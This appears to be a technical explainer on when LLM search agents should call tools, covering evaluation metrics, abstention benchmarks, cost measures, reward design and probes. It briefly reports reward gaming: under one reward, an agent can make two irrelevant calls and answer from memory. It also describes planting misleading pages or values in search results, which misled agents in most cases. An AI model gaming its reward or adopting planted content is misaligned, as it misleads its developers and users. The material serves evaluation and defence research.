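| **Search not needed** | 25 (true positives) | 15 (false negatives, or over-searching) |
| **Search needed** | 5 (false positives, or under-searching) | 55 (true negatives) |

Lin and colleagues chose "search not needed" as the positive class because they wanted to measure restraint. Precision is the share of unsearched questions that needed no search, here 25/30 or 83%. Recall is the share of questions needing no search that the agent left unsearched, here 25/40 or 62.5%. Their harmonic mean is

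F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives) = 50/70 = 71%.

An agent that always searches has no true positives, so its F1 is zero however many questions it gets right. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, behaved this way when Lin and colleagues tested it. It answered 39.4% of the questions correctly and had an F1 of zero. A model trained without search answered only 27.6% correctly, but its F1 was about 43%. (The paper prints 27.6%, which is the precision.)

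The score of zero depends on which class is treated as positive. If "search needed" is the positive class, an agent that always searched would score 75% on the 100 questions above, and an agent that never searched would score zero.

| Agent | F1, "not needed" positive | F1, "needed" positive | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Never searches | 57% | 0% | 29% |
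| The agent in the example | 71% | 85% | 78% |

If evaluators publish the four counts, readers can calculate whichever version they need.

A wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that a search would have helped. *When Should LLMs Search?* therefore describes running each question twice, once without search and once with a forced search, and labelling it "unsolved" if both runs fail. Labels also differ between models, so Lin and colleagues advise comparing F1 only between models trained from the same base model. The table also doesn't distinguish one search from ten, so *SAAS* (2026) adds a step-level measure of redundant search.

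### An audit of five products

Evaluators can also label questions by the date of the fact. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial products 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed were after the models' training cutoffs. Each product could use its developer's own search tool, and every question included the option "not enough information".

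GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Search raised their accuracy on the news questions from 37% and 24%, respectively, to 83%. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search. With "search not needed" as the positive class, F1 calculated from these counts is about 95% for GPT-5 mini and 72% for Mistral Small.

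GPT-5 mini and Grok seem to have responded partly to the wording of the questions. Over half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a cue and 82% of those without one, while Grok searched on 99% and 77%. A better test would include questions about current information that lack a time word and questions about settled facts that contain one.

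The two labelling methods also give some questions different labels. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 37% of the news questions without any tools, so a closed-book test would have labelled those questions "search not needed", though some of the answers were surely correct guesses among four options.

The study is small, with one run per question, and its search records were partly unusable. The researchers' code marked every Gemini run as a search, whether or not the model had searched, and they couldn't verify the record for Claude. An evaluator should log the actual search queries before calculating any of these scores.

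### Questions without an answer

Search can't help if a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test for this case, OverSearchQA, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Its 1,188 questions fall into three categories, and half of the questions are unanswerable.

| Category | Questions | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|---|
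| Answer unknown | 292 | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | "Where was the last world cup held?" |
| False premise | 384 | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" |
| Underspecified context | 512 | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" |

The researchers took unanswerable questions from existing collections, filtered them by hand and matched them with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. Matching makes it less likely that a difference in behaviour comes from a question's topic or length. Like other fixed sets, this one goes out of date. Its answer to the World Cup question is Qatar, which became wrong when North America hosted the 2026 tournament.

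An abstention counts as correct if the model says it doesn't know, corrects the false premise or asks what the user means. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100. Under its instructions, voicing doubt while continuing to search is not an abstention, which may count slightly against runs with search.

Xie and colleagues tested nine models, first without tools and then with search over a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. The table gives the averages.

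| Category | Right answers, no search | Right answers, with search | Correct abstentions, no search | Correct abstentions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% | 60.2% | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Underspecified context | 73.8% | 80.6% | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| All | 55.5% | 68.8% | 54.7% | 47.7% |

Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.3 points and lowered correct abstention by 7.0 points. The paper reports these as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

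In one example, the researchers asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, GPT-4o-mini replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it answered the reverse question, naming two lizards that eat small rodents, the Australian and Chinese water dragons. Kimi-K2 first said that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates, but after a search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

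Most of the average fall in abstention comes from a single small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average falls only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Seven of the other eight models also got worse, so the effect is probably real, but it was small for most of them. Even without search, the models gave definite answers to nearly half of the unanswerable questions, which is a larger problem.

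### Tokens Per Correctness

Xie and colleagues use Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average number of tokens used per correct response, to measure how much computation searching takes. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

cost of one question = output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions twice, once from memory and once with four searches per question. The input includes every retrieved passage, and a correct abstention counts as a correct response.

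| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 250 | 400 |
| Input tokens × 0.25 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 |
| Searches × 500 | 0 | 4 × 500 = 2,000 |
| Cost per question | 275 | 3,400 |
| Correct responses | 60 | 75 |
| TPC | 27,500 / 60 = 458 | 340,000 / 75 = 4,533 |

TPC is an average, so it understates what the improvement cost. The 15 additional correct responses took 312,500 more units, or about 20,800 each.

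The measure works well for choosing a setting for one agent. When the researchers raised the search limit for o4-mini, overall accuracy on this set went from 57.4% with no search to 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. Raising the limit further, up to 19, left accuracy at about that level or slightly below. TPC kept rising, from 722 with no search to 4,661 at a limit of three and 9,120 at 19.

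Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high also nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, with no clear improvement in its results. Right answers rose by 0.5 points (about three questions) and correct abstentions fell by 1.2 points (about seven questions), and both changes could easily be chance. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini, which searches at length before it writes a report, reached a TPC of about 38,900.

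A high TPC doesn't prove that an agent searched needlessly, although Xie and colleagues treat a rise in it as a direct sign of over-searching. In the worked example, TPC would rise tenfold even if every search had been necessary, because the cost per question grew far more than the number of correct responses. To measure unnecessary searching, the researchers took runs that had ended in a correct response, cut them off after each search and made the model answer at that point. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question where 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. This method needs several extra runs per question and leaves out searches in runs that ended in an incorrect response.

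The coefficient for searches also looks too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as 8,333 output tokens, not 500. With the corrected coefficient, TPC in the example would be about 46,300 with search. The paper's TPC figures therefore understate the cost of searching relative to the cost of writing.

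TPC also leaves out how long the user waits and, like right-or-wrong scoring, how much harm a wrong answer does. An evaluator can include the harm by giving it a dollar value. At the prices above, the 100 questions cost about 2 cents from memory and $2.08 with search, so each additional correct response costs about 14 cents. If a wrong answer would cost the user more than that, searching is cheaper overall despite its much higher TPC.

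### What affects abstention

The collection an agent searches affects both its TPC and whether it abstains. Xie and colleagues compared Wikipedia copies from 2025 and 2018, a noisy collection of web text without Wikipedia, and live web search. With the noisy text, TPC was 3.6 times as high as with the newer Wikipedia, but abstention was the second best of the four. Plainly useless results may make it easier to recognize that there is nothing to find. Live web search gave the most correct answers, but with lower abstention.

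The content of the retrieved pages seems to matter more. An LLM judge marked a page as negative evidence if the page indicated that the question was flawed or had no answer. Models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved pages were negative, but on only 16% to 20% when none were. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows, so only 13% to 22% of the retrieved pages were negative.

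This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the pages. If many pages debunk a question, the model would probably recognise it as flawed even without them. When the researchers added ten invented negative documents per question to the collection, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. That experiment is inconclusive, because the search engine may have ranked the documents too low for the models to receive them.

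Earlier turns in a conversation can also influence the agent. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini by asking it up to eight other questions before an unanswerable one. It abstained less as the conversation grew longer if all the earlier questions were answerable, but its abstention held steady or improved slightly if they were all unanswerable. TPC rose in both cases. A test that asks each question in a fresh conversation may therefore overstate how well an agent abstains in ordinary use.

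Changing the instructions helped more than changing the collection. The table gives averages for six models with search.

| Method | Right answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Also give examples of when to abstain | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Have the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
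| Add negative documents to the collection | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

A short warning raised correct abstention by 10 points, more than search had lowered it, and reduced accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.5 points. Much of the failure to abstain may therefore come from models treating every question as answerable. The examples worked best, but they closely resemble the test. They include questions about who will be president of the United States in 2050 and what the capital of the moon is.

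### Newer models

The models tested in OverSearchQA date from 2025 or earlier. The closest later test, *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), has 889 unanswerable questions in the same three categories. Each question takes two to five steps, one of which has no answer. The models had to abstain for the right reason and were not told that they could abstain.

Search lowered the share of correct refusals for nine of ten models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 31.6% to 17.0% and GPT-5.4 from 28.5% to 25.2%. Qwen3.5-397B was the only model that improved with search, and its 42.9% was the highest score with search. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for all the models, so these scores may not reflect their best performance. The effect was in the same direction as in the earlier study, and underspecified questions were again the hardest.

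*HopRefusalBench* also reports that, compared with running without search, search turned 20% to 67% of correct refusals into failures and corrected only 4% to 17% of failures. The net effect is smaller than these rates suggest because failures without search were much more common than correct refusals. GPT-5.4 refused correctly 28.5% of the time without search. Search made 36.4% of those cases wrong, a loss of 10.4 points, and corrected 9.9% of the other 71.5%, a gain of 7.1 points, for a net loss of 3.3 points.

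A question can also have an answer that the search tool can't reach. Search engines return their closest matches even when none is relevant, so the agent gets no signal that the search has failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied this by removing the answers to 557 questions from a copy of Wikipedia, so that any right answer had to come from the agent's memory.

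Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on at most 2.3% of these questions. They answered 28% to 42% correctly from memory and 35% to 53% wrongly, though the automatic grading probably overstates the errors. By contrast, the agents in the blocked-evidence test on BrowseComp often failed on questions they could answer without tools.

The researchers then had the tool reply that it had found no reliable results. Average abstention rose from 24% to 84% for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 1.4% to 3.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For those two, a system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence raised abstention more, to 17%. The tool's reply required the researchers to know which answers were missing. A simple detector that used only the search engine's scores detected missing answers on 16% to 37% of the questions for the smaller Qwen3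 model.

More abstention wasn't always an improvement. On the questions from Natural Questions, the instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate from 0.4% to 21.4%. Wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%, while right answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. Most of the new abstentions replaced right answers, which helps only a service that must cite a source for every statement.

### Should an agent always search?

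In the search-decision table, a search counts as wasted if the model could have answered from memory. But the agent doesn't have the evaluator's answer key, so it can't be sure that its remembered answer is right. Searching lets it check that answer, can reveal that a fact has changed since training, and gives the reader a source to inspect. Always searching can also be more accurate. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Search-R1 answered slightly more questions correctly than the selective agent they had trained.

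But every search costs money and takes time. Lin and colleagues add that needless searches expose an agent to noisy or malicious pages and can leak sensitive data, such as a patient's details in a query. Always searching also makes an agent less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable, at least when it has no instruction about such questions.

Whether a search is worth making depends on how much it improves the chance of a right answer and how costly an error is. If *p* is the chance of a right answer from memory, *q* the chance with search, *h* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of searching, then searching pays when

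(q − p) × h > c.

The audit by Pathirage and Srijomkwan gives realistic values. All five products answered at least 98.5% of the common-knowledge questions correctly without search, so search could add at most 1.5 percentage points. At half a cent per search, it would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 33 cents. On the news questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 46 points, so it would be worthwhile if an error cost more than about one cent. If bad pages make *q* lower than *p*, searching isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

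Xie and colleagues also argue that how much an agent should search depends on the use. They suggest stopping early in casual conversation, searching longer for a medical diagnosis if that reduces errors, and covering everything in legal research, where the idea of searching too much mostly doesn't apply. The table extends their examples.

| Use | Better policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research and medical guidance | Always search | Errors are costly and readers need sources |
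| News, prices and office holders | Always search | The remembered answer may be out of date, and the question may contain no hint of this |
| Casual questions about settled facts | Search selectively | Memory is nearly always right and delay is annoying |
| Questions that contain private information | Search selectively, with the private details removed | Queries can leak data |
| Ambiguous questions or false premises | Ask or correct the user first | More pages can't supply what the user left out, and may suggest a false answer |

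An agent that always searches can still abstain if it first judges whether a question is answerable, then searches on every question that passes. In the OverSearchQA tests, such a check raised correct abstention by 11.3 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. It would miss questions whose flaws only appear partway through, as many do in *HopRefusalBench*, so the agent also needs to be able to stop after a search.

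To choose a search policy for a particular service, an evaluator can run the agent on a sample of real questions in three modes: never searching, always searching, and deciding for itself. If the agent is as accurate when it decides for itself as when it always searches, the extra searches add expense without improving accuracy. If it is less accurate, the evaluator can use the questions it got wrong without searching to decide when to require a search.

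## Training an agent to search only when it needs to

How much an agent searches depends largely on how its developers trained it. Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts to answer questions and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't reward the agent for searching less.

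### How Search-R1 learned to search

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the model that later searched on every question in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The training repeats four steps.

1. Sample. The model receives a question and writes its reasoning. When it writes a search query between two markers, the program searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the three best passages to the text. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on its actions.
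2. Reward. A run earns 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
3. Compare. The program compares each reward with the reward it expected. In PPO, the version behind the main results, a second network predicts the expected reward. In GRPO, a simpler version, it is the average over several runs on the same question.
4. Update. The program makes the text of better-than-expected runs more likely and the text of worse runs less likely. It leaves out the retrieved passages, because the model didn't write them.

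Excluding the retrieved passages from the training update raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's average accuracy on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. Ordinary RAG reached 30.4%, and the same training without a search engine reached 27.6%.

Suppose the model runs five times on a question about *Wonderwall Music*, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three runs give the right answer, after zero, one and three searches, and two give a wrong one. The average reward is 0.6, and each right run scores 0.4 above it, so the update encourages all three equally, although one of them needed no search. Jin and colleagues found that the number of searches rose during training.

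Under the earlier rule, a search is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a right answer by enough to justify the resources it uses. Zeng and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone ignores those resources, so even a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point justifies a call. This doesn't explain calls that lower accuracy, as tool calls did for most models on easy mathematics problems, because a correctness reward should already discourage them.

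An agent can also learn to search in response to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions and mathematics problems, and put a tag resembling a web index number before every factual question. When they then put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. The test is artificial, but the commercial products that searched more often when a question contained a word such as "recent" may have learned a similar shortcut.

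Yang and colleagues removed the effect by using an LLM judge to mark each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and subtracting 0.5 for each unnecessary call. The search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. It is easy to judge that a sum needs no web search, but it would be harder to judge whether a particular model can recall a particular fact.

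### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch, the method Lin and colleagues developed, trains the model to answer questions first and to decide about searching afterwards.

1. Practise answering. For each training question, the model makes ten attempts from memory and five with search, and earns 1 for each right answer. The update compares attempts from memory only with each other, and does the same for attempts with search.
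2. Label the questions. The model answers each question again from memory, several times. If at least half of the answers are right, the label is "yes", meaning that memory is enough.
3. Train the decision. The model reasons about whether it knows enough, writes "yes" or "no", and earns 1 if this matches the label.
4. Use the agent. The model makes its decision, and a new prompt then tells it either to answer from memory or to search.

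The table shows averages across seven question sets for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the agent searched when a question required it, and how often it did not search when a question didn't require it.

| Training method | Right answers | Decision F1 | Balanced accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, no search tool | 23.1% | ≈36% | 50% | 0 |
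| Correctness reward with search (Search-R1) | 38.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 1.64 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 69.7% | 0.77 |
| Bonus for a correct search decision | 34.1% | 51.3% | 74.0% | 1.00 |
| IKEA, an earlier method | 35.3% | 47.7% | 70.3% | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 76.3% | 1.08 |

The F1 of 36% is recalculated because the paper again prints the precision in its place. The model without search has a higher F1 than Search-R1 for deciding whether to search, but each model makes the same decision on every question, so both have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

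AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and answered 2.1 percentage points fewer questions correctly. At half a cent per search, AdaSearch saves about 0.28 cents per question, so Search-R1 is the better choice if an error costs more than about 13 cents (0.28/0.021). This calculation doesn't count the value of time, and AdaSearch was also about 20% faster.

An agent that searches less is also less likely to come across a harmful page. Lin and colleagues planted one at the top of the first search result, and it misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and AdaSearch in 76.7%. AdaSearch was safer only because it searched in 80% of these cases, while Search-R1 searched in 97%. The page misled both agents about 95% of the time when they searched. The researchers tested no model above 7 billion weights. Larger models remember more, so they might be able to skip more searches.

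### How call penalties cause under-searching

The simplest way to discourage searching is to reduce the reward for each search. Lin and colleagues tested a version in which a right answer after *n* searches gets a reward of 1 − 0.05*n* and a wrong answer gets 0. In theory, this should prevent only searches that add little to the chance of a right answer. If one search raises that chance from 40% to 70%, the expected reward rises from 0.40 to 0.665 (0.70 × 0.95), so the agent should search.

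The agent stopped searching on many questions it couldn't answer from memory. Of the questions it didn't search on, it could answer only 36% from memory, compared with 45% for AdaSearch. Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced searches per question from 0.77 to 0.67 and accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%.

The way GRPO scales rewards may be part of the cause. It divides each run's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs on an easy question all give the right answer, after zero, one, one and two searches. Without a penalty, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, which scale to scores of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A penalty of 0.25 gives the same scores. Easy questions therefore push the model strongly away from searching even when the penalty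 is small, and this may carry over to hard questions.

A wrong answer also gets zero reward whether or not the agent searched, so the penalty doesn't encourage the agent to try searching on questions it keeps getting wrong. IKEA adds 0.05 to the reward when the agent searches but still answers wrong. The decision bonus in the table above adds 0.5 when the agent searches on a question that the untrained model usually got wrong, or doesn't search on one that model usually got right. If the bonus is too large, it competes with the reward for correct answers. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.8% as Lin and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.1 to 1.0.

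Several methods from 2026 try to discourage only useless calls.

- *CoBRA* (2026) runs each question with the tool blocked at the first step and again with a tool call forced, then trains on the difference in reward.
- *ToolVision* (2026), a method for tools that process images, rewards tool use only on questions where such paired runs show that the tool helps. It also penalises calls beyond a limit.
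- *CRISP* (2026) considers only runs with a right answer and favours those in which a larger share of the steps contributed evidence. A long run can still score well if its searches were useful.
- *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) lets the agent search freely for a set number of rounds before an efficiency penalty applies.

Developers of agents for long research tasks often want them to search more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a small bonus for each tool call, up to 30 calls, because an agent may need to try many wordings before it finds the right page. The bonus applies only if the answer earns some reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls, to discourage the agent from answering from memory. An agent can still make two irrelevant calls and then answer from memory. The developers look for this in the records of runs, but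 the reward doesn't prevent it.

The table shows what the same four runs would earn under different rewards, if IKEA allows three searches and the decision bonus is 0.5.

| Reward | Right, no search | Right, two searches | Wrong, no search | Wrong, two searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| IKEA | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.05 |
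| Decision bonus, answer not in memory | 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Judge's penalty, both searches unnecessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| LexiHorizon's bonus for more calls | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus for making more search calls makes sense when nearly every training question requires a long search. The same bonus would also teach an agent to look up settled facts, so developers have to choose the reward and the mix of questions together.

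### Unnecessary code in mathematics

In the mathematics tests by Zeng and colleagues, the tool was a Python interpreter. Models often called it on problems they had solved without it in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts. The researchers offer two explanations.

One explanation is that models misjudge what they know. To correct this, the researchers collected pairs of runs on the same problem, one reaching the right answer with at most one call and the other making many. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the run with fewer calls more likely relative to the other. Calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, while average accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 points respectively.

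Most of ReTool-32B's reduction in calls came on school problems, where calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American math competition, they fell only from 3.1 to 2.5. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 one, but each set has only 30 problems. The drop in calls after the remedy is also weak evidence for the explanation, because training a model on runs with few calls would probably reduce its calls whatever had caused them.

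The other explanation is the reward. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness alone, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on right answers. In the final tests, the model made 1.7 calls per problem instead of 5.1 and was 1.1 points less accurate on average. A model with 32 billion weights made about 60% fewer calls and was slightly more accurate. The evidence for this explanation is stronger, because changing the reward removed most of the calls with little loss of accuracy.

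The same penalty of 0.05 did more harm to the small search agent that Lin and colleagues trained. The difference in tools probably explains much of this. A model can often do a calculation without the interpreter, but it can't work out an unfamiliar fact without searching. Zeng and colleagues tested only mathematics with code, and warn that their findings may not apply to search engines.

### Reading the need for a tool from the model's internal state

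Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, argue that models contain the information needed to decide when to call a tool but fail to act on it. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 types of task, each with three levels of difficulty, covering calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing a program. Without tools, six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The hard factual questions are about invented people and events, so a model has to look them up.

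By default, the models called tools more than once per task on average, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers tried several instructions, and also had the models reason before acting about whether they needed a tool. The table gives average changes from the default for the 15 task types that don't require a chain of calls.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in calls per task |
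|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 points | −0.06 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −8.4 points | −0.46 |
| Reason first, then "only if necessary" | −15.8 points | −0.82 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | −1.7 points | −0.48 |

The mild instruction had almost no effect, and the strong one suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. The strong instruction lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on hard tasks and 6.3 on easy ones, although it removed fewer calls on the hard tasks. The average for reasoning first is misleading because the two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call. With Qwen3-14B, reasoning first reduced calls by 28% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The probe did better on that model, reducing calls by 45% and accuracy by 1.3 points.

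A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal state. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. The researchers take these numbers at the last word fragment of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

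where *x* is the list of numbers, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. To find the weights, the researchers used 900 tasks labelled by whether the model had failed without tools. Fitting takes seconds on an ordinary processor, and the probe adds less than a millisecond per task. Given one random task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, it gives the first a higher probability 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

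If *p* is below a chosen threshold, the program starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with a sentence saying that a tool is needed. A task with *p* = 0.4 therefore gets a tool at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces tool calls and eventually lowers accuracy. The paper's description of the method has this the wrong way round, but its results are clear. The table shows the trade-off for Qwen3-4B.

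| Threshold | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No probe | 89.2% | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 74.7% | 0.29 |

The probe was also more accurate than asking the model directly. Using Qwen3-4B's own yes-or-no judgement to choose the opening sentence gave 87.1% accuracy at 0.76 calls per task, 3.3 points below the probe. Fine-tuning the same model on up to 6,000 examples of good decisions barely changed its number of calls. Results vary between models, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points at a threshold of 0.5, partly because it often did not follow the opening sentence.

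The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that models "already know". The probe may partly detect signs of difficulty in the prompt, such as very long numbers or unfamiliar names, which the researchers accept they haven't ruled out. The probe was also less reliable on six sets of ordinary factual questions, where it ranked a random pair of questions correctly 64% to 84% of the time.

On those sets, the paper reports up to 56% fewer searches with no loss of accuracy. The largest saving was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the probe reduced the total from 670 searches to 297. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory reduced it almost as far, to 312. Accuracy was 39.2% with the probe and 36.0% with the prompt, a difference of eight questions out of 250. Much of the saving may therefore come from fewer repeated searches rather than better decisions about whether to search. The best threshold for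 each set was also chosen using the test questions, which favours the probe.

### Choosing an approach

The approaches differ most in the access they require. Someone who uses a commercial model through its developer's interface can usually change only the prompt. A probe requires access to the model's internal state, and the other methods require changing its weights.

| Approach | Access needed | Training cost | Calls saved | Change in accuracy |
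|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | Prompt only | None | About 35% | −8.4 points |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | Internal state | 900 labelled tasks and seconds of computing | 38% | −1.7 points |
| Preference pairs (mathematics) | Weights | 1,024 attempts per training problem, then fine-tuning | 23% and 83% | About +1 and +3 points |
| Penalty per call (mathematics) | Weights | Further reinforcement learning | 67% and about 60% | −1.1 and about +0.6 points |
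| Penalty per search | Weights | Reinforcement learning | 53% | −4.9 points |
| AdaSearch | Weights | Reinforcement learning in two stages, mostly on four data-centre chips | 34% | −2.1 points |

The methods can't all be ranked from the table, because the rows come from several experiments with different models, tasks and starting points. The first two rows can be compared with each other, and so can the last two. The probe saved about as many calls as the prompt and lost much less accuracy. AdaSearch saved fewer searches than the flat penalty per search but lost less accuracy, so it is a safer starting point for an agent that answers factual questions. A probe is worth trying first on any open model because it needs few resources and the operator can change its threshold at any time.

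AdaSearch and the probe both learn from labels based on what the model could answer when the developers tested it. If a company later changes its chief executive, the model may still answer from memory when asked who holds the post. Retraining on new labels would correct this until the next change. It would take less work to add a fixed rule that makes the agent search for facts that change, even when it has been trained to answer them from memory.

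## Testing whether a wrong source displaces a right answer

Even when an agent is right to search, the page it finds may be wrong and make its answer worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model had the correct value of an identifier, but a web search returned a different one, and the system calculated its final answer from the wrong value. Such cases are hard to collect because nobody knows in advance which pages contain errors, so evaluators plant an error themselves and check whether it affects the answer.

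### How the test works

The test has four steps.

1. Find the baseline-correct questions, preferably with several closed-book attempts at each.
2. Alter the evidence. The evaluator replaces the right answer in the tool return with a chosen wrong one and leaves the rest alone.
3. Rerun. The agent answers the same questions with the altered evidence.
4. Count. An answer counts only if it gives the planted value, because other mistakes may have nothing to do with the altered evidence.

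A control run with unaltered evidence shows how often the agent gives the planted value without seeing it, and whether it answers correctly when the tool works.

The results give two rates:

adoption rate = answers that give the planted value / questions on which that value reached the agent

override rate = the same fraction, counting only baseline-correct questions.

Suppose an agent receives planted values on 200 questions, of which it can answer 120 from memory.

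| | Questions | Answers with the planted value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 120 | 60 | 50% (override rate) |
| The model doesn't know the answer | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| All | 200 | 130 | 65% (adoption rate) |

Only the override rate indicates that the agent trusts its tools too much. It covers the 60 adoptions in which the agent could have given the right answer but gave the planted one instead. In the other 70, shown in the middle row, the agent had no right answer of its own, and people give agents tools precisely for such questions.

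The adoption rate also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose a second agent knows 60 of the 200 answers, and adopts the planted value on 6 of those and on 124 of the other 140. Its adoption rate is also 65%, but its override rate is only 10%. An override can still be reasonable when the source is usually reliable and the model's memory is uncertain.

### Earlier tests of knowledge conflicts

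A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's memory and a document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by swapping names, dates and numbers in passages. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

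At the time, this counted as the wrong response. Longpre and colleagues worried that a model that ignores its documents can't keep up with changing facts, so they measured how often it stuck to its old answer:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + planted answers).

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 altered questions, the planted answer to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%, because other answers are excluded. On questions the models had been trained on, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as model size grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Adding altered passages to the training data lowered it from 29.5% to 2.6%. However, this training makes a model follow whatever passage it receives, which later studies treat as the problem.

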